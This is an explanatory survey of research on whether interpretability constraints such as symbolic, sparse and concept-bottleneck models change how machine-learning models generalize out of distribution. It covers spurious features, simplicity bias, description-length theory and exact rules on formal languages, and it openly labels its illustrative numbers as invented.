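# Does forcing a model to be interpretable change how it generalizes out of distribution?

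## What would it mean for interpretability to change generalization?

Interpretable machine learning builds models whose computation people can follow. Such a model may be a short equation, a list of if-then rules, a network with few connections, or a classifier that reports a bird's wing colour and bill shape before naming the species. Researchers mostly want these models so that a doctor or an engineer can check them. Some also hope that they hold up better on unfamiliar data, because a readable form leaves less room for strange rules that happen to fit the training examples. A model's generalization is how well it does on examples outside its training set, and whether readability improves it depends a good deal on the kind of unfamiliar data.

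### Three kinds of shift

Training fits a model to examples from a distribution, a source that yields some inputs and labels more often than others. New examples from the same source are in distribution (ID), and examples from a different source are out of distribution (OOD). The difference between the two sources is called a distribution shift. Experiments on interpretable models mostly use one of three kinds of shift.

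The inputs can be corrupted. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes ImageNet-C, which applies 75 corruptions such as noise, motion blur and JPEG compression to the test photographs of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset. The objects and labels stay the same.

A shift can also break a correlation that held in training. In the textbook's example, a system learns to recognize two office workers, each in their own jacket, and then has to recognize one of them in the other's jacket. The jacket is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but not under the shift, and a rule that relies on such a feature is called a shortcut.

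Test problems can also be larger or longer than any in training, and a model can then fail even if nothing in the training data is misleading. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard case, a network of ReLU units, each of which passes positive numbers through and outputs zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. Inside the training range, it can fit a curve like x² with many short pieces, but beyond its last bend it continues in a straight line while the curve keeps getting steeper.

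Making a model interpretable may help with one kind of distribution shift but not another. For example, if a model has no access to an image's background, misleading backgrounds can't affect its predictions, but this gives it no particular protection against motion blur.

### Why the training data leave the answer open

Suppose a training set has photographs of 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds, and 95 of the birds in each class appear on their usual background, water or land. A rule based only on the background scores 95%. If 95 of the birds in each class appeared on the other background instead, the same rule would score 5%. A rule based on bills and feet could score 100% in both cases, but the two rules disagree on only ten of the 200 training photographs. If every training bird appeared on its usual background, the rules would agree on all of them, and more photographs of the same kind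 would not help tell the rules apart. Somebody would have to specify, from outside the data, that the label depends on the bird.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) ran a real version of this experiment in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, placing 95% of each class on its usual background. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 showed waterbirds on land. A standard image network, ResNet-50, reached 97.3% average accuracy on ID test images but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, including those 56, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning much that carried over to new ones.

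A learning problem is underspecified, or underdetermined, when many models fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) points out that this is always the case for a network with more parameters than training examples. The disagreement can be systematic. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 models trained to classify strings of brackets, which clustered around different rules on unseen strings.

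With better data, OOD scores vary only slightly more than ID scores. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, provides several training sources per task and a separate OOD set for choosing among models. Excluding two datasets with small test groups, the average standard deviation of the scores was 2.6 points OOD and 2.0 points ID.

When several rules fit the training data, which one a model learns depends on the form of the model, the optimizer, or a regularizer (anything that makes training favor some well-fitting solutions over others). Neural networks already tend to learn simple functions, which is known as simplicity bias. An agent trained on rewards can learn a wrong goal, much as a classifier can learn to rely on an image's background. An interpretability constraint can also affect which rule the model learns.

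### Explanations and constraints

A post-hoc explanation cannot change how a model generalizes, because it describes a model that has finished training. A heat map of the pixels that mattered most, for instance, leaves the model's output on every possible input unchanged. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also objects that these explanations are often a second model built to imitate the first, and that an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Someone may notice from the heat map that the network is using the water behind a bird and retrain it, but then the retraining, not the heat map, changes the behaviour.

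Explanations can be underdetermined too. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine translation data in which all doctors are male and all males are doctors. A neuron that fires on these examples could represent "doctor" or "male", and only data from outside that distribution can show which.

An interpretability constraint restricts a model's training or form so that people can follow its computation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical test: the readable parts must lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them changes the output. By this test, a "post-hoc concept bottleneck" is a constrained model despite its name. It reuses a trained network but adds a new predictor on top that works through named concepts, so it can behave differently from the original.

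Constraints can act on generalization in a few ways. They can exclude solutions outright. A straight line cannot fit a wiggle, however much the training data wiggle. They can instead leave every solution available and make some cheaper. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for this softer version, with polynomials as the example. Take a polynomial with terms up to the 15th power and train it to minimize

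misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. High powers cost more, so the polynomial uses them only when the data demand it. In Wilson's tests this did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial, at every amount of training data. His argument concerns ordinary ID generalization, though, and under a shift the cheap solution can be the wrong one. Sagawa and colleagues saw this with a strong L2 penalty, which charges for large weights and has nothing to do with readability. Average accuracy barely moved, from 97.3% to 95.7%, while accuracy on the worst group fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. Under the penalty the network could no longer fit everything, and it gave up the rare combinations.

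Whether a constraint excludes a solution or only discourages it also affects which inputs the constraint holds for. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a term in the loss only encourages the desired property, whereas an architecture can guarantee it for every input, including OOD inputs. This guarantee covers the form of the computation. An architecture can force a label to depend only on "webbed feet" and "hooked bill" in any photograph, but the model may still detect webbed feet where there are none.

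Finally, a constraint can limit the inputs. A rule with no access to the background cannot be a background rule.

Most of the experiments constrain the model to be symbolic, sparse or concept-based. Symbolic models are equations, rule lists or short programs. In sparse models, most of the weights, activations or inputs are zero. Concept-based models first predict human-named properties, then compute the label from them.

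A model can belong to one of these families and still be unreadable. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which is well defined but too long for anyone to take in. Sparse networks are not necessarily understandable either, so an experiment on one may not test the effect of interpretability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), language models trained with most weights at zero handled simple tasks with circuits (the parts of the network that a behaviour needs) about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with comparable loss. Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found no such effect from pruning an image model, which means deleting weights after training. The surviving weights fell into cleaner groups, but the circuits behind individual classes, which took up about 15% of the dense network's nodes, were slightly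 larger after pruning. Results for gentler pruning vary. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) reports no change in how many units of a ResNet-50 matched human concepts until accuracy began to drop. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), light to moderate pruning sharpened the heat maps, while heavy pruning blurred the concepts.

### What could happen

A constrained model may fail less than an unconstrained one on shifted data. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) gives an example from particle physics. Models learned to distinguish the debris of W bosons from that of gluons, then were tested with the W bosons replaced by Z bosons, which look similar, or by top quarks, which do not. A model with a soft constraint towards simple functions did better than the unconstrained one in both tests. On top quarks, the unconstrained model ranked examples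 worse than chance.

Interpretability may also make no difference to generalization, though equal scores can mean that the test was too easy. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard classifier with a concept bottleneck on the same underlying network. On RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten well-separated classes, both kept nearly all their predictions under every disturbance in the main tests, which is weak evidence that the bottleneck has no effect.

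Interpretability could also change which inputs a model fails on without changing how often it fails overall, which is a changed failure mode. Suppose one model scores 60% on blurred images and 100% on images with unusual backgrounds, and another scores 100% and 60%. Both average 80%, but a study that tested only blur would find a 40-point gain for the second model, and a study that tested only backgrounds would find a 40-point loss. The difference also matters to users. If nine in ten of their images are blurred and the rest have unusual backgrounds, the first model will score 64% and the second 96%.

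Zhang and colleagues used an image generator to run attacks on bird images. The concept bottleneck stood up better to attacks on the numbers from which the generator draws a picture, and worse to attacks that altered named concepts. These were worst-case disturbances of generated images, so the pattern may not hold for real photographs. Rocha and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that models with a built-in symmetry are also protected unevenly. They argue that an output is subject to the limits of every fitted component on the path to it, so the axis along which such a model will fail can be predicted from its design. On that reasoning, a model built to ignore rotation should cope with angles absent from its training data, but the symmetry gives it no protection at unseen distances from the centre.

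A constraint can of course also make things plainly worse, as the L2 penalty did.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An interpretable model usually differs from its rival in several ways at once, and any of them might explain a gap OOD.

An interpretable model may generalize differently because it receives different inputs. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports a test on the birds-and-backgrounds data of Sagawa and colleagues. Retraining two kinds of concept model with only bird-related concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points, while retraining them with only background concepts lowered it by 7 to 12. All the models had to work through named concepts, so the changes in accuracy came from which concepts were on the list, not from that constraint.

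The models being compared also need to have the same loss, or the same reward if they are agents. When Sagawa and colleagues kept their strong penalty and changed the loss from average error to error on the worst group, worst-group accuracy rose from 21.3% to 84.6%. If they had introduced the penalty and the new loss together, readers could have attributed the improvement to the penalty.

ID accuracy matters because OOD accuracy often follows it. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documents near-linear trends between the two on several shifts, along with clear counterexamples. A constrained model may therefore do better or worse OOD just because it is better or worse at the original task. Matching ID accuracy removes this explanation, but the matched models may still generalize differently. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that ID scores are not a reliable way to choose a model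 for OOD use. *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) gives a good example, though it is not about interpretability. It compares five versions of a small language model that shared the data order, starting weights and all training settings, and differed only in how many of their attention heads used a particular function. That choice had little effect ID but a sharp, uneven effect under shift.

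Unequal tuning can also skew a comparison, because whoever proposes a method tends to try more settings for it than for the baseline. Sagawa and colleagues guarded against this by testing one of their own refinements at a single penalty strength per image dataset, so that it would not get many more tuning attempts than the other methods. Extra training can have a similar effect. In the pruning experiment above, Zhang gave a dense network the same additional training as a pruned one and found that this alone changed several interpretability measures about as much as pruning did. Researchers also should not tune on the shifted test data, since the shift is then no longer new to the model.

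Human knowledge is the hardest to hold fixed, because it is often part of what makes the model readable. Mucsányi and colleagues count labels, prior knowledge and even the engineers' experience among a method's resources, and warn that comparisons between methods with different resources are unfair. This problem affects CUB, a collection of bird photographs that is the main benchmark for concept bottlenecks. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), the usual version cuts 312 annotated attributes to 112 and sets each one by majority vote within a species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, regardless of what is visible in it. A concept model trained on these labels therefore receives a description of each species that a standard classifier does not. A fairer comparison would give the standard classifier the same descriptions,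 perhaps as an extra training target, without requiring it to use them when predicting the species.

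## When does a preference for simplicity help, and when does it pick the shortcut?

A readable model usually has to be a simpler one, with fewer rules, fewer connections or a shorter equation. Whether that helps under a distribution shift depends on whether the simplest rule that fits the training data is also the intended one, and there are good examples of both cases. Most come from ordinary neural networks, which already lean towards simple functions, but the reasoning applies to any learning method that penalizes complexity.

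### The case for simplicity

A model's description length is the number of bits it takes to write the model down. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, restate a standard argument for preferring short descriptions. At most 2ᵏ models have a description of k bits or fewer, so short models are scarce. A wrong model has to be lucky to fit every training example, and with few candidates it is unlikely that any of them gets that lucky. Suppose the correct rule takes k bits, and a learner returns the shortest rule that fits all n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

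(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 1,000-bit rule and 10,000 training examples, the bound on the error rate is about 7%, with 95% confidence. A shortcut of the same length that fits the whole training set gets the same guarantee as the correct rule. The guarantee no longer applies when new examples come from a different distribution.

Neural networks seem to have a built-in preference for simple functions, although they do not explicitly search for short descriptions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. Their network took seven yes/no inputs and gave one yes/no output, which allows 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The network could express nearly all of them. They drew random weights up to ten billion times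 and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, even one repeat would be extremely unlikely. Instead, some functions recurred often, and all the frequent ones were simple, meaning that their output tables compressed well. From the shape of the frequency distribution, they estimated that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The bias does not depend on the optimizer, since it appeared without any training.

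A bias towards simple functions might still be a side effect of whatever makes networks generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by starting one type of network from larger random weights, which weakened the bias. They trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until the network made no errors, then tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the network with the weaker bias did significantly worse. When the target was very complex, both did poorly. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance.

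They explain this by counting functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so complex functions will together be more likely than simple ones unless the probability of each function falls just as fast. In the standard network it falls at roughly 2⁻ᴷ, and the two effects cancel. In the weakened network, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but that was not enough to offset the larger number of complex ones.

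Mingard and colleagues also tried something close to an interpretability constraint. They set a maximum complexity and discarded every function above it. When the maximum was lower than the target's own complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training data. They made the fewest errors when the maximum matched the target's complexity exactly. Each further increase raised the random learner's errors but hardly affected the standard network, because that network rarely learned complex functions anyway. So a limit on complexity may add little to a learner that already favors simple functions, but all of these tests were ID and did not directly measure performance under shifts.

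### The case against

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which a feature's simplicity is measured by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if one class lies to the left and the other to the right, and four if the classes alternate in five bands, or slabs.

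Some of their datasets had one simple straight-line feature and many slab features, and each feature alone predicted the label perfectly. To find out which ones a trained network relied on, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy on the same amount of data once the simple feature was removed.

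The image version stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In these datasets the simple feature was at least as predictive as the others on the training distribution. Shah and colleagues also tried a simple feature that was only 95% predictive, alongside slab features that were each 100% predictive. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95% on ID test data, when 100% was possible. Their training accuracy was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they had presumably memorized many of the exceptions, much as Sagawa and colleagues' network did with its waterbirds on land. Tuning the optimizer did not stop the networks from relying on the simple feature. On the proposed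 datasets, neither did averaging several networks, nor adversarial training, in which the network also learns from inputs altered to fool it.

Researchers used these semi-synthetic image datasets because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition, according to Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They define the term for networks with a single hidden layer and establish the bias there. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) prove a version for the same kind of network when no straight boundary separates the classes. Early in training, the neurons that matter cluster around a few directions, which do not depend on how many neurons there are, so a wider network does not use a richer set of features. For one family of datasets, they show that the bias gets stronger late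 in training. They suggest that features from the middle of training may therefore transfer better to new data, and their experiments on digit-and-photograph images support this.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tried to get networks to learn the features that standard training ignores. Each image had four blocks showing a digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph, and every block predicted the label in training. They trained 32 standard networks from different random starts and tested them on images where only one block still predicted the label. The best network scored 99.7% when that block was the digit and about 50% (chance) for each of the others. Several regularizers made little or no difference, including one that favours smoother functions by penalizing the size of the network's gradients.

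They then trained 32 networks together with a penalty for responding to the same parts of the input. The best network for each block reached 82% on house numbers, 69% on clothing and 61% on photographs. These scores are not far below the 90%, 77% and 69% that networks reached when they had no other informative block to learn from. Teney and colleagues say that choosing among the 32 networks still requires information from outside the training data, such as a small OOD test set or an expert who looks at what each network responds to.

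### How much simplicity a task needs

Networks get part of their simplicity bias from the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard ReLU curve with curves that they optimized for generalization on each dataset. The new curves barely improved image classification, and some of them closely resembled curves already in wide use. They helped more with predicting numbers, modular arithmetic and tables of data such as electricity records, because they let the network learn more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks were generally worse than decision trees, and the learned curves closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied among those datasets.

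Decision trees also show that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. One split in a tree takes a few symbols to write, but it makes the output jump, and an ordinary network tends to learn a smoother function. A tree and a network that are both "biased towards simplicity" can therefore make different predictions for inputs between two training examples.

The best amount of simplicity depends on the shift too. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, took CLIP models, which OpenAI had trained on images and text, and strengthened their simplicity bias by smoothing the activation function. They then trained the models further on CIFAR-10. With one of the stronger settings, a ResNet-50 model's accuracy on a shifted version of the test set rose from 90.2% to 92.3%. Its ID accuracy also rose, from 96.0% to 96.7%,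 so part of the gain may just reflect a better classifier. The same setting reduced its accuracy under a standard gradient-based attack from 41.2% to 26.6%. On corrupted images, accuracy rose from 92.3% to 93.9% under defocus blur but fell from 38.6% to 26.2% under shot noise, a kind of random speckle. Average accuracy over nine corruptions fell by about one point, so the setting largely changed which corruptions the model failed on. A milder setting raised the average by 1.6 points.

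### Weighing complexity against data

Whether a preference for simplicity helps depends on the task. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory in which whether that preference selects the intended rule depends on the amount of training data.

Suppose you want to send someone the labels of N examples, and they already have the inputs. You first send a model p, which takes L(p) bits. You then use the model to compress the labels. A label y that the model considers likely is cheap to send, and one that it considers unlikely is expensive. The exact cost is −log₂ p(y|x) bits, so a label with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a label with probability 1/4 costs two. The whole message takes

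L(p) + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits.

This is called a two-part code. Averaged over many possible datasets of size N, the second part is N times the average cost of a label, which itself has two pieces. One is the randomness in the labels that no model could predict. The other, D(p), is the number of extra bits per example that you pay because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. The first piece is the same for every model and cannot affect the choice between them, so the shortest message comes from the model that minimizes

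L(p) + N·D(p).

A model's total over N examples is L plus N times D. The model with the smallest L has the lowest total when N is small, and the model with the smallest D has the lowest total when N is large. Two models have the same total when N equals the difference in L divided by the difference in D.

Marty and colleagues apply this to data that mix several environments, meaning sources in which the spurious features relate to the label in different ways. They compare three models:

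- The shortcut model uses a simple spurious feature, such as the water behind a bird. It has a low L and a high D.
- The robust model uses only features that relate to the label in the same way everywhere, such as the bill and feet. It costs more bits but fits the data better.
- The environment-reading model, which they call Bayes-optimal, works out from each input which environment it came from and then exploits whatever correlations hold there. It has the highest L and the lowest D, and it can fail in an environment that was absent from training.

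With little data, the learner picks the shortcut. It switches to the robust model at a lower bound, N_min, once there are enough examples to pay for the extra complexity, and to the environment-reading model at an upper bound, N_max:

N_min = (L_robust − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_robust)

N_max = (L_environment − L_robust) / (D_robust − D_environment)

A preference for simplicity gives the robust model when the amount of training data is between N_min and N_max. The preference is too strong below N_min and too weak above N_max. More varied training environments lower N_min because the shortcut then fits the training data less well. More data of the same kind helps below N_min but hurts above N_max.

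If the shortcut and the robust model fit the training data equally well, the difference in D is zero. There is then no N_min, because no amount of data will favor the more complex rule. This is true of most of Shah and colleagues' datasets, and of the previous section's example in which every training bird appears on its usual background.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to classify handwritten digits by whether they were below 5. They coloured each digit green or red, and reversed the meaning of the colours between two environments.

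In the first experiment, 75% of the images came from one environment and 25% from the other, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time. The shape of the digit predicted it every time. Colour is easier to learn, so under the theory a network trained on few examples will use colour and a network trained on more will use shape.

In the second experiment, the environments were the same size, which made colour useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict the label at most 85% of the time. But each image carried a watermark in its last column of pixels, one of 50 random patterns reserved for its environment. A network that had memorized all 100 patterns could identify an image's environment and then use colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. The theory predicts that networks will use shape at intermediate amounts of data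 and switch to the watermarks with more.

Calculating this requires L and D for each feature. D comes from a network's loss on held-out data. L is harder to get because nobody can compute the shortest description of a trained network, so Marty and colleagues estimated it by prequential coding. You train a network on the first few examples, use it to encode the next batch of labels, retrain on everything so far, and repeat. The early labels take more bits to encode than the late ones because the network has not learned much yet, and the total excess is an estimate of L. On a plot of loss against the number of training examples, it is the area between the learning curve and its final level. If each of the first 1,000 labels takes an extra half bit and later ones take no extra bits, L is 500 bits. To estimate L for one feature, the researchers shuffled the other features so that the network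 could learn only that one.

On this measure, a model is simple if the network can learn it from few examples, even if a person can't read it. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn because the network has already learned much of the structure they need. This presumably doesn't make those features easier for people to understand.

The theory predicted well when the networks would switch features. The researchers varied the noise in the features and the number of watermarks, then compared the dataset size at which the theory predicted a switch with the size at which it happened. The correlation between the two was 0.976. To find the actual switch, they shuffled each feature in the test images and checked which shuffle hurt performance more. With noisier colours, the networks stopped relying on colour at smaller dataset sizes, and with a larger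 set of watermarks, they needed more data before switching to watermarks. In the second experiment, reliance on shape rose, peaked and then fell as the dataset grew.

This is somewhat less of a forecast than it sounds, since the values it used came from learning curves of the same kind of network on the same kind of images. The theory adds a way to predict, from curves for single features, which features a network will use when it has all of them at once. Marty and colleagues point out that their candidate models use entirely separate features, whereas real networks blend them. Their networks also changed over gradually, where the theory has a sudden jump. The data were semi-synthetic, with real handwriting but invented colours and watermarks, and the networks had only two hidden layers. Testing larger ones would have taken a lot of compute, because every point on a learning curve requires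 training a new network from scratch.

It is also unclear how well the theory fits Shah and colleagues' result with the 95% feature. That feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so relying on it takes about 0.1 extra bits per example. A learner that followed the theory would switch to the slabs once it had ten examples for every extra bit needed to describe them. The networks did not switch, although they had enough data to learn the slabs perfectly when no other feature was available. Perhaps the slabs took so many bits to describe that the dataset was still below the threshold, or perhaps gradient descent settled on the simple feature and memorized the exceptions. The accuracy figures fit both explanations.

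### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the theory, and do not come from an experiment. Suppose the three models have these costs:

| Model | L (bits) | D (bits per example) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.5 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Environment-reading | 5,000 | 0 |

The robust model overtakes the shortcut at (1,000 − 100) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 2,250 examples. The environment-reading model overtakes the robust model at (5,000 − 1,000) / (0.1 − 0) = 40,000 examples. A learner with between 2,250 and 40,000 examples picks the robust model.

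Now add an interpretability constraint that multiplies the price of complexity by 10, perhaps a penalty on every line of a program or every connection in a network. The learner minimizes 10·L(p) + N·D(p), and the window moves to between 22,500 and 400,000 examples. These are the totals for two learners, one with 10,000 examples and one with 100,000:

| Examples | Price of complexity | Shortcut | Robust | Environment-reading | Learner picks |
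|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | normal | 5,100 | 2,000 | 5,000 | robust |
| 10,000 | ×10 | 6,000 | 11,000 | 50,000 | shortcut |
| 100,000 | normal | 50,100 | 11,000 | 5,000 | environment-reading |
| 100,000 | ×10 | 51,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | robust |

The same constraint harms the learner with 10,000 examples and helps the one with 100,000. A learner with 30,000 examples would pick the robust model with or without the constraint, so an experiment at that size would find no effect. Studies that differ only in dataset size could therefore accurately report harm, no effect, or benefit.

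The constrained learner, which gives L ten times the weight, behaves as though it had a tenth of the data, because minimizing 10·L + N·D gives the same choice as minimizing L + (N/10)·D. Marty and colleagues make the related point that limiting the training data can act as a regularizer, by leaving too little data to justify complex but unreliable rules. Throwing away data also makes it harder to learn the robust rule accurately, which this simple example leaves out.

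A hard limit on complexity works differently from a penalty. A limit of 2,000 bits rules out the environment-reading model, so the robust model is selected at every dataset size from 2,250 examples up. A limit of 500 bits leaves only the shortcut, and no amount of data will help. Mingard and colleagues saw something similar when they set the maximum complexity below that of the target, except that their learners had no shortcut available and failed to fit the training data. When there is a shortcut, the failure can be much harder to spot because ID accuracy may still be fairly high.

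Tuning the strength of the constraint for in-distribution accuracy is also unsafe. The model that reads the environment fits the training mix best, so with enough data, this tuning will tend to remove the constraint.

### Changing which features are cheap

Multiplying every complexity penalty by the same number can move the window of dataset sizes in which the learner picks the robust rule, but it cannot create one. If the robust rule in the example took more than 4,020 bits, the learner would never choose it. The learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the environment-reading model at 9,800 examples, and a larger or smaller penalty would only change the number of examples needed for that switch.

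A constraint can also change how long rules are relative to each other. Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose the model must use a language that already has a term for bill shape, which shortens the robust rule from 1,000 bits to 200. The robust model is then preferred from 250 to 48,000 examples, a window that is wider at both ends. If the same rule took 4,500 bits in another language, there would be no window. A concept vocabulary or a task-specific programming language can have either effect, depending on what its designers put in. This too is an illustration of the theory, and none of the experiments above measured these lengths for a real vocabulary.

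The extreme case is to remove some information from the model's input altogether. Yang and colleagues calculate how this changes description length. Let Π(x) be the part of the input x that the model receives. The description length of a rule f is then the length of the shortest rule g for which f(x) = g(Π(x)) on every input, or infinite if no such g exists. A rule about the background therefore has infinite length if the background is removed from the input. In the example, removing the shortcut this way makes the robust model the preferred one at any dataset size up to 40,000 examples, without lengthening any other rule.

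Yang and colleagues tested this on language models that solve nested problems, such as doubling a number, squaring the result and adding one. A standard chain-of-thought model writes all its working into one long text and can look back at any of it. A recursive model starts a fresh context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. Both models trained on the same solutions and the same next words, and differed only in how much of the text they could see. On problems like those in training, the recursive model needed fewer examples, but the standard model caught up when given more. The standard model's accuracy collapsed on solutions only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones.

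The standard model could express the right rule, since Yang and colleagues prove that it can imitate the recursive model with a constant number of extra layers and a constant-factor increase in parameters. But the long text also allows shortcuts. If the answer to an inner subproblem stays visible and happens to equal the final answer throughout training, copying it is a shorter rule than doing the calculation. Yang and colleagues also prove that a model can be perfect on complete solutions from the training distribution and still fail when given one of the subproblems by itself.

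This result is evidence about restricting what a model sees, not about interpretability itself, because the recursive model wasn't designed to be readable. It shows how much such a restriction can help when a general preference for simplicity favors the wrong solution.

Changing the activation function is a milder way to alter a network's preference for simplicity, and it has a milder effect. Teney and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that paired a digit with a photograph. A standard ReLU network did no better than chance on the photographs. With an activation function optimized for photographs, the network shifted towards using them, but it never did as well on them as a network trained on photographs alone, and after long enough training it again relied mainly on the digits. To find that activation function, the researchers needed validation images in which only the photograph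 predicted the label, so they had already decided which feature the network should use.

Hiding part of the input requires a similar decision. Hiding the surrounding text helps the recursive model because each subproblem can be solved from its own description. If the answer did depend on that text, the learner could not express the correct rule at any length and would have to learn a wrong one.

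## Do equations and exact rules hold beyond the training range?

If you learn long addition on three-digit numbers, the same method works on thirty-digit ones. A model that had learned an exact rule like this would also work on inputs much larger than its training examples. Equations, counters and finite sets of states can express such rules, but they can also express wrong rules that fit the training data. Formal languages are a good place to start, because researchers can sometimes prove that a trained network is correct on inputs of every length.

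A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules. In the language aⁿbⁿ, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. Once the first b appears, the rest of the string is fixed, so the network should predict b until the counts match and then predict the end of the string. A network that counts can do this at any length, unlike one that has memorized the common lengths.

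### Measuring a network in bits

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimize

|H| + |D:H|,

which is the two-part code from the previous section. |H| is the length of the network in bits, covering its units, their activation functions, the connections and the weights, and |D:H| is the length of the encoded training data.

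Each weight is a fraction, encoded as one bit for the sign plus codes for the numerator and denominator. The code for a whole number is a one for each of its binary digits, then a zero, then the digits themselves, so that a decoder can tell where the number ends. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) gives the weight 2/5 as an example. The number 2 is 10 in binary and becomes 11010, while 5 is 101 and becomes 1110101. With the sign bit, the weight takes 13 bits.

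The usual penalties, L1 and L2, measure a weight's size rather than the number of bits needed to encode it. L1 uses the weight's absolute value, and L2 uses its square. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well et al., 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. Encoding 0.1 as 1/10 takes 13 bits, while encoding 0.02234 as 1,117/50,000 takes 57, yet the L2 penalty for 0.02234 is about 20 times smaller. A small weight with many digits can store a lot of information, in principle even the whole training set, while adding little to either penalty.

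The number of bits does not change smoothly as a weight changes, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. Lan and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a large population of networks. It copies networks with a lower total, randomly changes the copies' weights and structure, and uses them to replace networks with a high total.

### Correct at every length

For aⁿbⁿ, the search found a network with a single hidden unit that counts up by one for each a and down by one for each b. The training strings had at most 22 a's, but the network is so small that Lan and colleagues (2021) could trace its values for any n. They proved that its probabilities are right to within one in a million at any length. They also proved that another network, trained on 400 pairs of numbers, adds binary numbers of any size. They tried 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks on the same tasks,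 and none got every predictable symbol right.

A proof can also show where a network is wrong. The network for balanced brackets never closes a bracket that isn't open, however deep the nesting. But its probability of opening another bracket falls from 1/3 at depth one to 1/9 at depth ten, whereas the true grammar's is 0.3 at every depth. Deep nesting was rare in training, so this error added few bits to the training loss.

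With two kinds of bracket, a network has to remember the order in which they opened, and the search did not find a correct solution. A correct network that Lan and colleagues built by hand did score better on the objective here, with a total of 147,804 bits against 148,497 for the best network the search found.

Ordinary training might also fail just because the search is poor. Lan, Chemla and Katzir trained 3,360 configurations of the LSTM, a standard recurrent network with a memory, on aⁿbⁿ strings with n up to 21. The best one was correct up to n = 72, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. An LSTM they built by hand is correct for every n, so the architecture can express the rule.

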